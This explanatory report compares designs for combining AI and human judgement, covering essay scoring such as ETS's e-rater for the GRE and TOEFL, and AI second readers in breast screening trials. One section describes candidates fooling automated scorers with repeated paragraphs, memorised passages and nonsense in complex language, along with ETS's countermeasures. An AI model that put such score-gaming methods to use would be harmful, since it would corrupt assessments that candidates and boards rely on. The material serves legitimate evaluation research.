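The usual reason given for counting the AI's mark is that its strengths complement a person's. A person can follow an argument, and a program applies the same criteria to every essay. Agreement with human marks does not establish this, because it is evidence only that the program can predict the mark a person would give. *Use of e-rater in Scoring of the TOEFL iBT Writing Test* (Haberman, 2011) discusses weighting the AI and human marks to predict the mark that human raters would be expected to give a candidate's two essays.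 Such weights would also favour essays that suit the raters' shared tastes.

The more the AI influences the result, the more evidence boards need, so the check marker needs the least. Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker leaves all three designs open in England, but Joanna Williamson writes that using AI as a "primary marker" would also break the rules. A composite that gave the AI most of the weight might make it the primary marker. She lists quality assurance of marking among the welcome uses of AI, and Bauckham (2026), in *Ofqual boss*, also calls it promising. Ofqual therefore leans towards the check marker.

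### The GRE, with a program as check marker

ETS, an American testing company, has published detailed results on all of this. It runs the GRE, a test for admission to postgraduate study, and the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. GRE candidates used to write two essays, one giving their view on an issue and one evaluating someone else's argument. Two people marked each essay from 1 to 6, and a third person marked it if the two marks differed by more than a point.

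In 2008 ETS replaced one of the two human markers with e-rater, a program that measures features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary and weights them to predict human marks. It is much simpler than a large language model. The version ETS preferred for the GRE leaves out the two features that compare an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic, so it hardly measures content.

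*The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects the studies behind this decision. ETS tried e-rater on more than 750,000 essays and required its marks to correlate with a person's at 0.70 or more, and at no more than 0.10 below the correlation between two people. The average e-rater mark could differ from the human average by at most 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.10 for any group of candidates.

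Across all essays, e-rater passed easily. On the issue essays, it agreed with a person better than two people agreed with each other, by 0.06 on average. But on those essays it marked candidates in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than people did, and on the argument essays it marked African American candidates up to 0.18 standard deviations lower. Averaging the e-rater and human marks equally would have carried half of each difference into the results, so ETS decided to use e-rater only as a check.

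If e-rater's mark was within half a point of the person's, the person's mark stood. Otherwise a second person marked the essay and the candidate got the average of the two human marks. Because people give whole marks and e-rater gives decimals, this meant roughly that a second person was needed when e-rater's rounded mark differed from the first person's. ETS chose this threshold because, at that setting, no group of candidates showed a difference that exceeded its limits.

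ETS expected the rule to require a second human mark for 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays. That would average about 1.44 human marks per essay, down from at least two. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) gives a total of more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012. At the expected rates, ETS would have needed about 575,000 second human readings that year.

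To find out how accurate the cheaper marking was, ETS looked at 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. It used the final score from one sitting, based on at least four human marks, as the standard. The table shows how often the score from the other sitting came close to it.

| Marks on each essay | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
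| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| Average of one person and e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

This is a better test than agreement on the same essay, because the candidates wrote new essays and a lucky or unlucky mark on one occasion did not carry over to the other. The check gave most of the improvement that a second person would have added. The average did 1.1 points better than two people, but each percentage has a margin of error of about one point, so the lead may be partly luck.

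In an older study, about 1,700 students wrote GRE essays and supplied coursework and university grades. The table shows how each kind of essay mark correlated with trained raters' marks on the coursework, and with grades in courses that required a lot of writing.

| Marks on each essay | Coursework | Grades in writing courses |
|---|---|---|
| e-rater | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One person | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| One person and e-rater | 0.33 | 0.33 |
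| Two people | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Two people and e-rater | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Here, adding e-rater's mark to one person's mark helped, but less than adding a second person's did. Adding it to two people's marks did not help, and on coursework the correlation fell, as the break-even rule predicts when the extra marker is weak enough. This was an early version of the program, and trained essay raters may share tastes with the people who marked the test. Even so, the results usefully correct the agreement figures, which made e-rater look at least as good as a second person on issue essays.

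### Why e-rater treated some groups differently

The gap was large for candidates from mainland China, whose essays in a sample of issue essays averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human markers. It was much smaller for candidates from Taiwan, who share the same first language, so language was an unlikely cause. ETS's researchers suspected that coaching schools in mainland China taught candidates to memorise long, grammatical passages that would fit almost any topic. Human markers marked such passages down as irrelevant, but e-rater did not recognise them.

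In a later analysis, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) found that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content. They trace part of the difference between e-rater's marks and human marks to how each is produced. People seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a person might refuse a high mark to any essay that misses the point, but when features are added up, good grammar can make up for that. They also conclude that the check design, which limited the gap allowed between the two marks, prevented harm to candidates' final scores.

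ETS also tested how the design would cope with a badly trained program. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), Breyer, Attali and colleagues deliberately biased the model to imitate training on weaker candidates. The bias increased the need for extra human marks by 5 to 8 per cent. With a check marker, then, much of the effect of a faulty AI is extra marking, which the board can see in its flag rate.

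### From checking to counting

In the TOEFL, e-rater's mark counted towards the result, partly because it agreed well with human markers. On more than 205,000 essays, e-rater's marks correlated with a person's at 0.76, while two people's marks correlated at 0.70. One person and e-rater marked each of the two essays, according to *E-Rater Background*, published around 2020 by the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources. ETS has changed the test since then, so this may no longer be the case.

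The GRE has moved in the same direction. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, used six samples of essays and six ways of calculating the score to argue for combining the human and machine marks. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from a test-preparation firm, describes the later rule. If the human marker and the e-rater program closely agree, the candidate gets the average of their marks. If they do not, a second person marks the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. This is cautious, because the program's mark counts only when it is close to the person's. If the two marks could differ by at most half a point, the program could change an essay's mark by no more than a quarter of a point.

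ETS's researchers have been more wary of generative models, which mark from written instructions without training on marked essays. Joanna Williamson reports two of their studies from 2024. Casabianca and colleagues examined GPT-4's marking of a high-stakes writing test and judged the evidence too weak for ETS to report its marks, unless ETS combined them with e-rater's marks, human marks or both. They wanted better evidence that GPT-4 would give the same mark again, and a larger comparison with human marks. They also warned that validating an off-the-shelf model is expensive, even though running it is cheap.

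Johnson and Zhang asked GPT-4o to mark essays without showing it any marked examples. The gap between its marks and human marks varied by the writer's race and ethnicity. It also predicted a writer's ethnicity better than it predicted the essay's mark. They could not identify which features of the essays were responsible. OpenAI has since replaced both models, and the 2026 tests on GCSE answers were far more favourable, but they measured agreement with examiners, which cannot rule out this kind of problem.

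### The designs compared on one essay

A worked example shows how each design affects error. Suppose a person's errors on the 40-mark essay have a spread of 3 marks and the AI's have a spread of 2.5, with a correlation of 0.3 between them. The board has already corrected both for severity. If their marks differ by more than the board's tolerance of 4, a second person marks the essay. That person's errors also have a spread of 3 and, to keep the sums short, are uncorrelated with the other two markers' errors.

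The plain average comes first:

variance of its error = (3² + 2.5² + 2 × 0.3 × 3 × 2.5)/4 = 4.94

so its error spread is 2.2. The best possible weights, 0.37 for the person and 0.63 for the AI, improve this only from 2.22 to 2.18.

The gap between the two marks has a variance of 3² + 2.5² − 2 × 0.3 × 3 × 2.5 = 10.75, or a standard deviation of 3.28. The marks differ by more than 4 on 22 per cent of essays. Sending those essays to a second person therefore requires an average of 1.22 human marks per essay.

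With the AI as check marker, the final mark normally comes from one person, and that person's error is part of the gap. The gap is then informative, whereas it reveals nothing about the average of two equally good markers. In this example, every mark of gap predicts 0.63 marks of error in the person's mark. If the person gives an essay 6 marks more than the AI does, the person's mark is on average 3.8 too high. The person's error spread is 2.55 on the unflagged essays and 4.22 on the flagged ones. Averaging in a second person reduces the 4.22 to 2.59, and the overall figure is

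√(0.78 × 2.55² + 0.22 × 2.59²) ≈ 2.6

If the AI's mark counts and the board averages all three marks on flagged essays, the spread is 2.20 on unflagged essays, 1.83 on flagged ones and 2.1 overall. The table lists the designs and then shows the same calculation with an error correlation of 0.8.

| Design | Human marks per script | Error spread at correlation 0.3 | Error spread at correlation 0.8 |
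|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI alone | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AI as check marker, two people averaged if flagged | 1.22 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Person and AI averaged | 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Person and AI averaged, two people averaged if flagged | 1.22 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Person and AI averaged, all three averaged if flagged | 1.22 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Person and AI with the best weights | 1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
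| Two people | 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 or more |

At a correlation of 0.3, marking by one person and the AI, with a second person for flagged essays, is as accurate as marking by two independent people and needs 39 per cent fewer human marks. The third reading lowers the error spread only from 2.22 to 2.12, and the board would get nearly the same result by choosing the essays for it at random.

The check marker design is clearly more accurate than one person but slightly less accurate than the AI alone, because the AI's mark, the more accurate of the two, never counts towards the result. This design, which Ofqual favours, is the weakest of the combinations in this example. Its advantage is that every mark that counts comes from a person, which Bauckham argues candidates are entitled to expect of public exams. It would also compare much better if the AI were the less accurate marker, as e-rater was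 when ETS compared its marks with coursework.

The GRE rule that PrepScholar describes corresponds to the fifth row. In this example it does slightly worse than a plain average, even though it uses more human marks, because on flagged essays it discards the AI's mark and keeps the first person's less accurate one. Large errors can reverse this result. If the AI misreads the handwriting and gives 12 marks too few, averaging all three marks leaves the result 4 too low, but the two people's average is unaffected. If the first person makes the large error, averaging all three is safer. The rule therefore suits a board whose AI makes more large errors than its markers do.

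When the AI's errors and the human marker's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the plain average of their marks is less accurate than the AI mark alone. For these error spreads, the break-even point is a correlation of 0.65. The tolerance now flags only 3 per cent of essays, so a second person rarely sees one, and the check marker barely improves the accuracy of the human mark. If the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with every marker's errors, the markers' errors must also correlate with each other, at 0.28 or more. This raises the figure for two people to at least 2.4.

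The assumption about the second person matters much less. If that person's errors also correlated at 0.3 with the AI's, no figure in the middle column would change by more than 0.1.

### If human marking gets worse

Every design in the table except the AI alone depends on a competent human mark. Joanna Williamson warns that widespread AI marking could reduce the number of teachers who work as examiners, and so the expertise they take back to their schools. The danger is greatest where the AI replaces people, as when ETS cut its human marks by more than a quarter after bringing e-rater into the GRE. An English board that added an AI to its single marking would still need all its current markers, and some of them would also have to mark flagged scripts.

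If the human error spread rises from 3 to 4, however, the plain average has an error spread of 2.7, and the check marker's figure rises to 3.1. The plain average is worse than the AI alone once the human spread passes about 3.6. The board could bring the spread down to 2.4 by reducing the human weight to 0.2, but it would need true marks to know that it should. The flag rate would rise from 22 to 32 per cent, but the board could not tell from that alone whether the people or the AI had got worse. It could tell from seed scripts, as long as the agreed marks come from examiners who still mark regularly.

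The AI's standard can also go out of date. A system trained to copy examiners reproduces their judgement from one point in time, while examiners' ideas of good work change with the curriculum. If the AI's mark counts for half the result, it pulls results towards the older standard. If the AI is used as a check marker instead, the same drift would lead to more flagged scripts.

### Candidates who write for the AI

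Candidates may learn what earns high marks from a program. In an early experiment, ETS invited 27 people, including linguistics professors and its own writing specialists, to fool e-rater. They wrote 30 essays intended to get too high a mark, and e-rater marked 26 of them higher than human readers did. Zhang describes an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times and got the highest mark from e-rater and the lowest from people. ETS later added filters that send repetitive essays straight to human readers.

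Newer marking systems can be easier to fool. Joanna Williamson cites 2023 work by Lottridge and colleagues that compared marking engines built on BERT, a Google language model, with an older engine. The BERT engines more often gave undeserved marks to shuffled words, off-topic essays and nonsense written in complex language.

A candidate gains very little by fooling an AI that only checks the human mark, because the AI's mark never counts. If the AI and human marks are averaged equally, the candidate keeps half of any marks the trick adds. Setting a tolerance for the difference between the two marks catches the 37 repetitions but misses subtler methods. In the worked example, a style that adds 3 marks to the AI's score stays within the tolerance on 60 per cent of essays and raises the final mark by 1.5 each time.

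Memorised passages are one of these subtler tricks, and ETS responded with software that looks for text shared between candidates' essays. ETS considers AI-written essays mainly a problem for unsupervised work, since invigilators can keep the tools out of an exam room. But invigilators cannot stop candidates from memorising passages a chatbot wrote, and the same software may help against those.

### Groups whose work gets flagged more often

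Joanna Williamson recommends monitoring whether gaps between human and AI marks affect some groups more than others, which could happen because of language patterns unrelated to the skill being tested. Being flagged more often does not in itself harm a group, because a second human mark makes the result more accurate. But the flags are not spread evenly between marks that are too high and marks that are too low.

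If the AI gives one group 2 marks too many and everything else is as in the worked example, the AI and human marks differ by more than the tolerance on 30 per cent of the group's essays instead of 22 per cent. When the first person marks too harshly, the gap from the AI's mark widens and a second person usually raises the mark. When the first person is too generous, the two marks are close and nobody checks the essay again. The group's final marks are therefore 0.26 too high on average, even though the AI's mark never counts towards them. For a group that the AI marks too harshly, the final marks are too low.

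This leak is much smaller than the other designs' leaks. The plain average passes on one of the two marks. Averaging all three marks on flagged essays barely helps, since it still passes on 0.93 of a mark, and the GRE's later rule passes on about 0.54. The small leak is consistent with Ramineni and Williamson's finding that the check design protected candidates' scores. A board can remove most of the effect by rescaling the AI's marks separately for each group before applying the tolerance.

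### A third marker who knows which mark is the AI's

Joanna Williamson notes that whoever reviews a flagged script must be confident in weighing the merits and risks of human and AI marks. This is difficult. A gap between two examiners usually comes from their individual judgement, but ETS's guidelines point out that a gap between a person and a program may also come from a systematic difference between them. A reviewer who sees that an examiner gave 18 and the AI gave 26 may side with the examiner out of loyalty or distrust of the AI, or defer to the AI because of its good record.

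Reviewers make the final marks less accurate if they habitually side with either the person or the AI. In the worked example, the error spread on the flagged essays is 4.2 for the first person's marks and 3.1 for the AI's. If the reviewer always chose the person's mark, the design's overall error spread would be 2.8, worse than using the AI alone. Always choosing the AI's mark would give 2.4. Averaging the two marks with a third mark given blind gives 2.1.

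The third marker should therefore follow the commit-first rule. After that, knowing which mark is the AI's helps them look for the mistakes typical of each, such as handwriting that the AI misread or a page that the examiner skipped.

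## Breast screening with an AI as one of two readers

In breast screening, researchers have replaced one of the two human readers with an AI and checked the results against biopsies. European programmes invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Two readers, mostly radiologists, examine the images separately and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, further readers arbitrate or two or more radiologists review the case together in a consensus meeting. Some centres arbitrate every case that either reader would recall, even when both agree. A recalled woman has further scans and, if doubt remains, a biopsy to determine whether she has cancer.

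An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal result and before the next screening. The readers may have missed it, but interval cancers are an imperfect guide to what readers miss. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of the 119 cases.

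A second human reader finds more cancers and also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screenings, the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Blinded second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Arbitration aims to remove false alarms without losing cancers, and a team led by Nuala Healy found that consensus review did so, according to AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*

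Second readers, like second markers, are influenced by the first decision when they can see it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analyses the screening of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres. A second reader who could see that the first had recalled a woman was more likely to recall her too. Only disagreements went to arbitration, so a recall that the second reader followed was not reviewed there. When second readers could not see the first decision, the centres recalled fewer women, and 22.1 per cent of those recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6 per cent when second readers could see it. The number of cancers found did not clearly change.

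### An AI in the second reader's place

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested the simplest replacement, an AI in place of one of the two radiologists. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*) had two radiologists and an AI each read the images of 55,581 women blind. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists who could see all the AI's results discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Because all three read every case, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

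| First readers | Cases sent to consensus | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI halved the number of first readings done by humans but sent 21 per cent more cases to consensus. The radiologist and the AI together found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did, with slightly fewer false alarms. They found 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged and missed 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged, so the AI was useful partly because it made different mistakes from the radiologist it replaced.

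The figures for the AI alone are less certain. The consensus readers knew when neither radiologist had seen anything suspicious, which probably helped them dismiss the AI's false alarms. A programme with no human first reader would not have that information. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the same knowledge also led the consensus readers to dismiss some real cancers. If so, the study underestimates how many cancers the AI could find.

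### Whose flags the arbitrators believe

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a later analysis comparing how the same study's consensus readers treated flags from different sources.

| Who flagged the case | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
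| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The consensus readers recalled more than half of the women whom both radiologists, but not the AI, had flagged, and very few of those recalled had cancer. They recalled only about one in 22 of the women whom the AI alone had flagged, and more than a fifth of those recalled had cancer. They seem to have set a stricter standard for the AI's flags. The researchers point out that the AI may instead be responding to signs that radiologists find hard to see. Interval cancers among the women sent home will show how many of the dismissed flags were right.

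In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up, and replaced the original second reader's decision with that of an AI made by Google. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's own rules. The study judged decisions against known outcomes, which included cancers found at the original screening, between screenings and at the next screening.

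| | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases arbitrated at centre 1 (disagreements only) | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Cases arbitrated at centre 2 (every recall) | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Cancers flagged before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Women without cancer recalled after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, the pair with the AI flagged nearly ten percentage points more of the cancers than the pair without it. After arbitration, its lead was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The remaining benefit was mainly less work. Human first readings fell by 46 per cent, after allowing for images that the AI could not read. If one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time fell by 36 per cent at one centre and 44 per cent at the other.

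The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. From the detection rates that Warren and colleagues report, the AI had flagged about 437 such women, so the arbitrators rejected about one correct flag in five. They rejected only 13 of about 330 correct flags for cancers that people had found at the original screening, but 80 of about 105 (76 per cent) for cancers found later, either between screenings or at the next round. They also rejected 74 per cent of the AI's flags on women without cancer, so for cancers that the original readers had missed, the arbitrators could hardly tell the AI's correct flags from its wrong ones.

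The readers' decisions to overrule the AI are more understandable because many of its correct flags were partly luck. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where experts had recorded the cancer's position, the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the right place along with others. The readers could also compare the images with earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI.

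Simulations that leave out how arbitrators behave may overstate the benefit of AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of the same Google system at five NHS screening services, replacing the second reader with the AI in a simulation raised cancer detection by 17.7 per cent. In Warren's study, which used real arbitrators, the rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. The two studies used different groups of women, but arbitration probably explains much of the gap.

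An AI can also check the work after two people have finished, as a check marker does. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*, tried this with 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom ordinary double reading had cleared. Readers looked again and recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers already found. Arbitrators had previously cleared four of the 11, so the AI's flag changed the decision in those cases. Most reviews took less than 30 seconds. The extra check increased the reading work by 6 per cent and recalls by 11 per cent.

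### An AI that sorts cases or prompts the reader

The Swedish MASAI trial used an AI's scores to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

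The radiologists saw the score from the start but displayed the AI's marks on suspicious areas only after reading the images themselves. The researchers wanted the score to anchor the readers, making them less inclined to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancers in those with high scores.

Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group, 29 per cent more than the 262 in the control group. False alarms were almost the same, at 772 and 765. The AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and 3.8 per cent of its cases went to a consensus meeting, against 3.7 per cent in the control group. The readers did not always follow the AI. Their instructions were to recall everyone in its highest risk category, about 1 per cent of cases, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39 per cent of those women. The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from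 the sorting, the visible scores or the marks on the images, because the AI group had all three.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, then counted the interval cancers over two years and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the result doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. It does show that the rate was not more than 20 per cent higher, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93 and presents them as fewer missed cancers, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

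Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 interval cancers. The other 65 or so might have surfaced after more than two years, or might never have caused harm. The number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise, which is reassuring, but among invasive cancers the largest rise was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Results from later screening rounds will help show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

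*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany, in a project called PRAIM. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI. Two radiologists still read every case. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if a radiologist had judged an examination normal when the software rated it very suspicious. The alert prompted the radiologist to look again at a marked area. The safety net comes close to a commit-first rule.

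The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted its suggestion in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12 per cent of all those in the AI group. The other radiologist would have found some of these cancers anyway.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination and used it more often for easy cases, so the two groups differed. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and the recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. Without adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The finding that AI did not raise false alarms therefore depends on the adjustment, which makes it weaker evidence than MASAI's.

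PRAIM also shows whether an AI's confident decisions are safe to accept without human review, which the Texas exam figures did not. People found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations that the AI tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800, compared with about one in 70 among the rest. These counts exclude cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed.

| Study | Closest exam arrangement | Cancers found | False alarms | Human work |
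|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Blind human and AI marks, then discussion | Slightly more | Slightly fewer | Half the first readings, more consensus cases |
| London centres | Blind human and AI marks, then arbitration | No clear change | No clear change overall | Less, despite more arbitration |
| Aberdeen | AI as check marker after double marking | More | More | Slightly more |
| MASAI | Routing by AI score, with seen marking | More | No clear change | 44% fewer readings |
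| PRAIM | Double marking with a commit-first prompt | More | No clear change after adjustment | Still two readers |

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies from 2017 to 2024, covering 1.03 million screenings. Arrangements with AI found as many cancers as double reading and recalled as many women. The review ends before the full MASAI results and PRAIM, but it included retrospective studies and several ways of using AI, so not every arrangement can be expected to bring a large gain.

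### When the results carry over to marking

Cancers are rare in screening, at about five to seven detected per 1,000 women. An AI that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, so a high rate of agreement with radiologists is almost no evidence that an AI can find cancers. Most arbitrated cases are also false alarms; in the London study, only 584 of 8,732 (7 per cent) involved women with cancer. Similarly, when an exam board sets a tight tolerance to catch blunders, most of the differences it flags will not be blunders. Screening programmes accept the false alarms because a missed cancer can be fatal, but a board can reasonably choose a wider tolerance.

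The screening results are therefore a fair guide to finding rare, serious mistakes, such as a missed page, or rare cases, such as a fraudulent insurance claim, but they provide little evidence about ordinary marking error, which affects nearly every essay.

Screening also ends in one yes-or-no decision, and a warning from either reader is enough for a closer look. Averaging the two readers' scores could cancel out such a warning. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each scored suspicion from 0 to 100 and the programme recalled women at 50. If the radiologist gave a woman 20 and the AI gave her 75, the average would be 47.5 and she would not be recalled. The 19 cancers that only the AI flagged in Stockholm were found because one reader's warning was enough.

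This rule works badly for essay marks, where the nearest equivalent is to keep the higher of two marks, as some English boards did in 2017. If each marker's errors have a standard deviation of 3 marks and are unrelated, keeping the higher mark inflates the result by 1.7 marks on average. Taking the mean of the two marks avoids this bias.

Breast screening can let either reader raise an alarm because a better test follows. Even with AI support, about 70 per cent of the women recalled in MASAI did not have cancer, and further scans and biopsies cleared them. In exam marking, a third marker provides only another opinion, with the same kinds of error as the first two. Some other organisations do have a better check available. An insurer can send someone to inspect a damaged roof, and a university can question a student about a suspect dissertation. In those cases it makes sense to let a person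 and an AI each refer a case without the other's agreement.

The better test helps only with the cases that are sent to it. In London, the first reader and the AI together flagged only about a third of the interval cancers, and arbitrators then dismissed most of those. A new AI reader will therefore not improve detection much if arbitrators still apply the old standard. An exam board that adds an AI as second marker could have the same problem if a senior examiner settles every disagreement and usually sides with the human mark.

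A screening programme can discover such problems from later evidence, but slowly. Women joined MASAI in 2021 and 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in 2026. In the meantime the AI's tendency to flag cases can change, much as a marker's severity does. In Aberdeen the AI flagged 14.6 per cent of women, compared with 13.0 per cent in an earlier test at the same site. When the Google system ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, the researchers found that its threshold needed resetting. Exam boards can detect such a shift sooner by using seed scripts.

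An insurer may never learn which of the claims it paid were fraudulent, because successful frauds go unreported. If it copies the screening arrangement, it also has to investigate a random sample of the claims that both the person and the AI passed.
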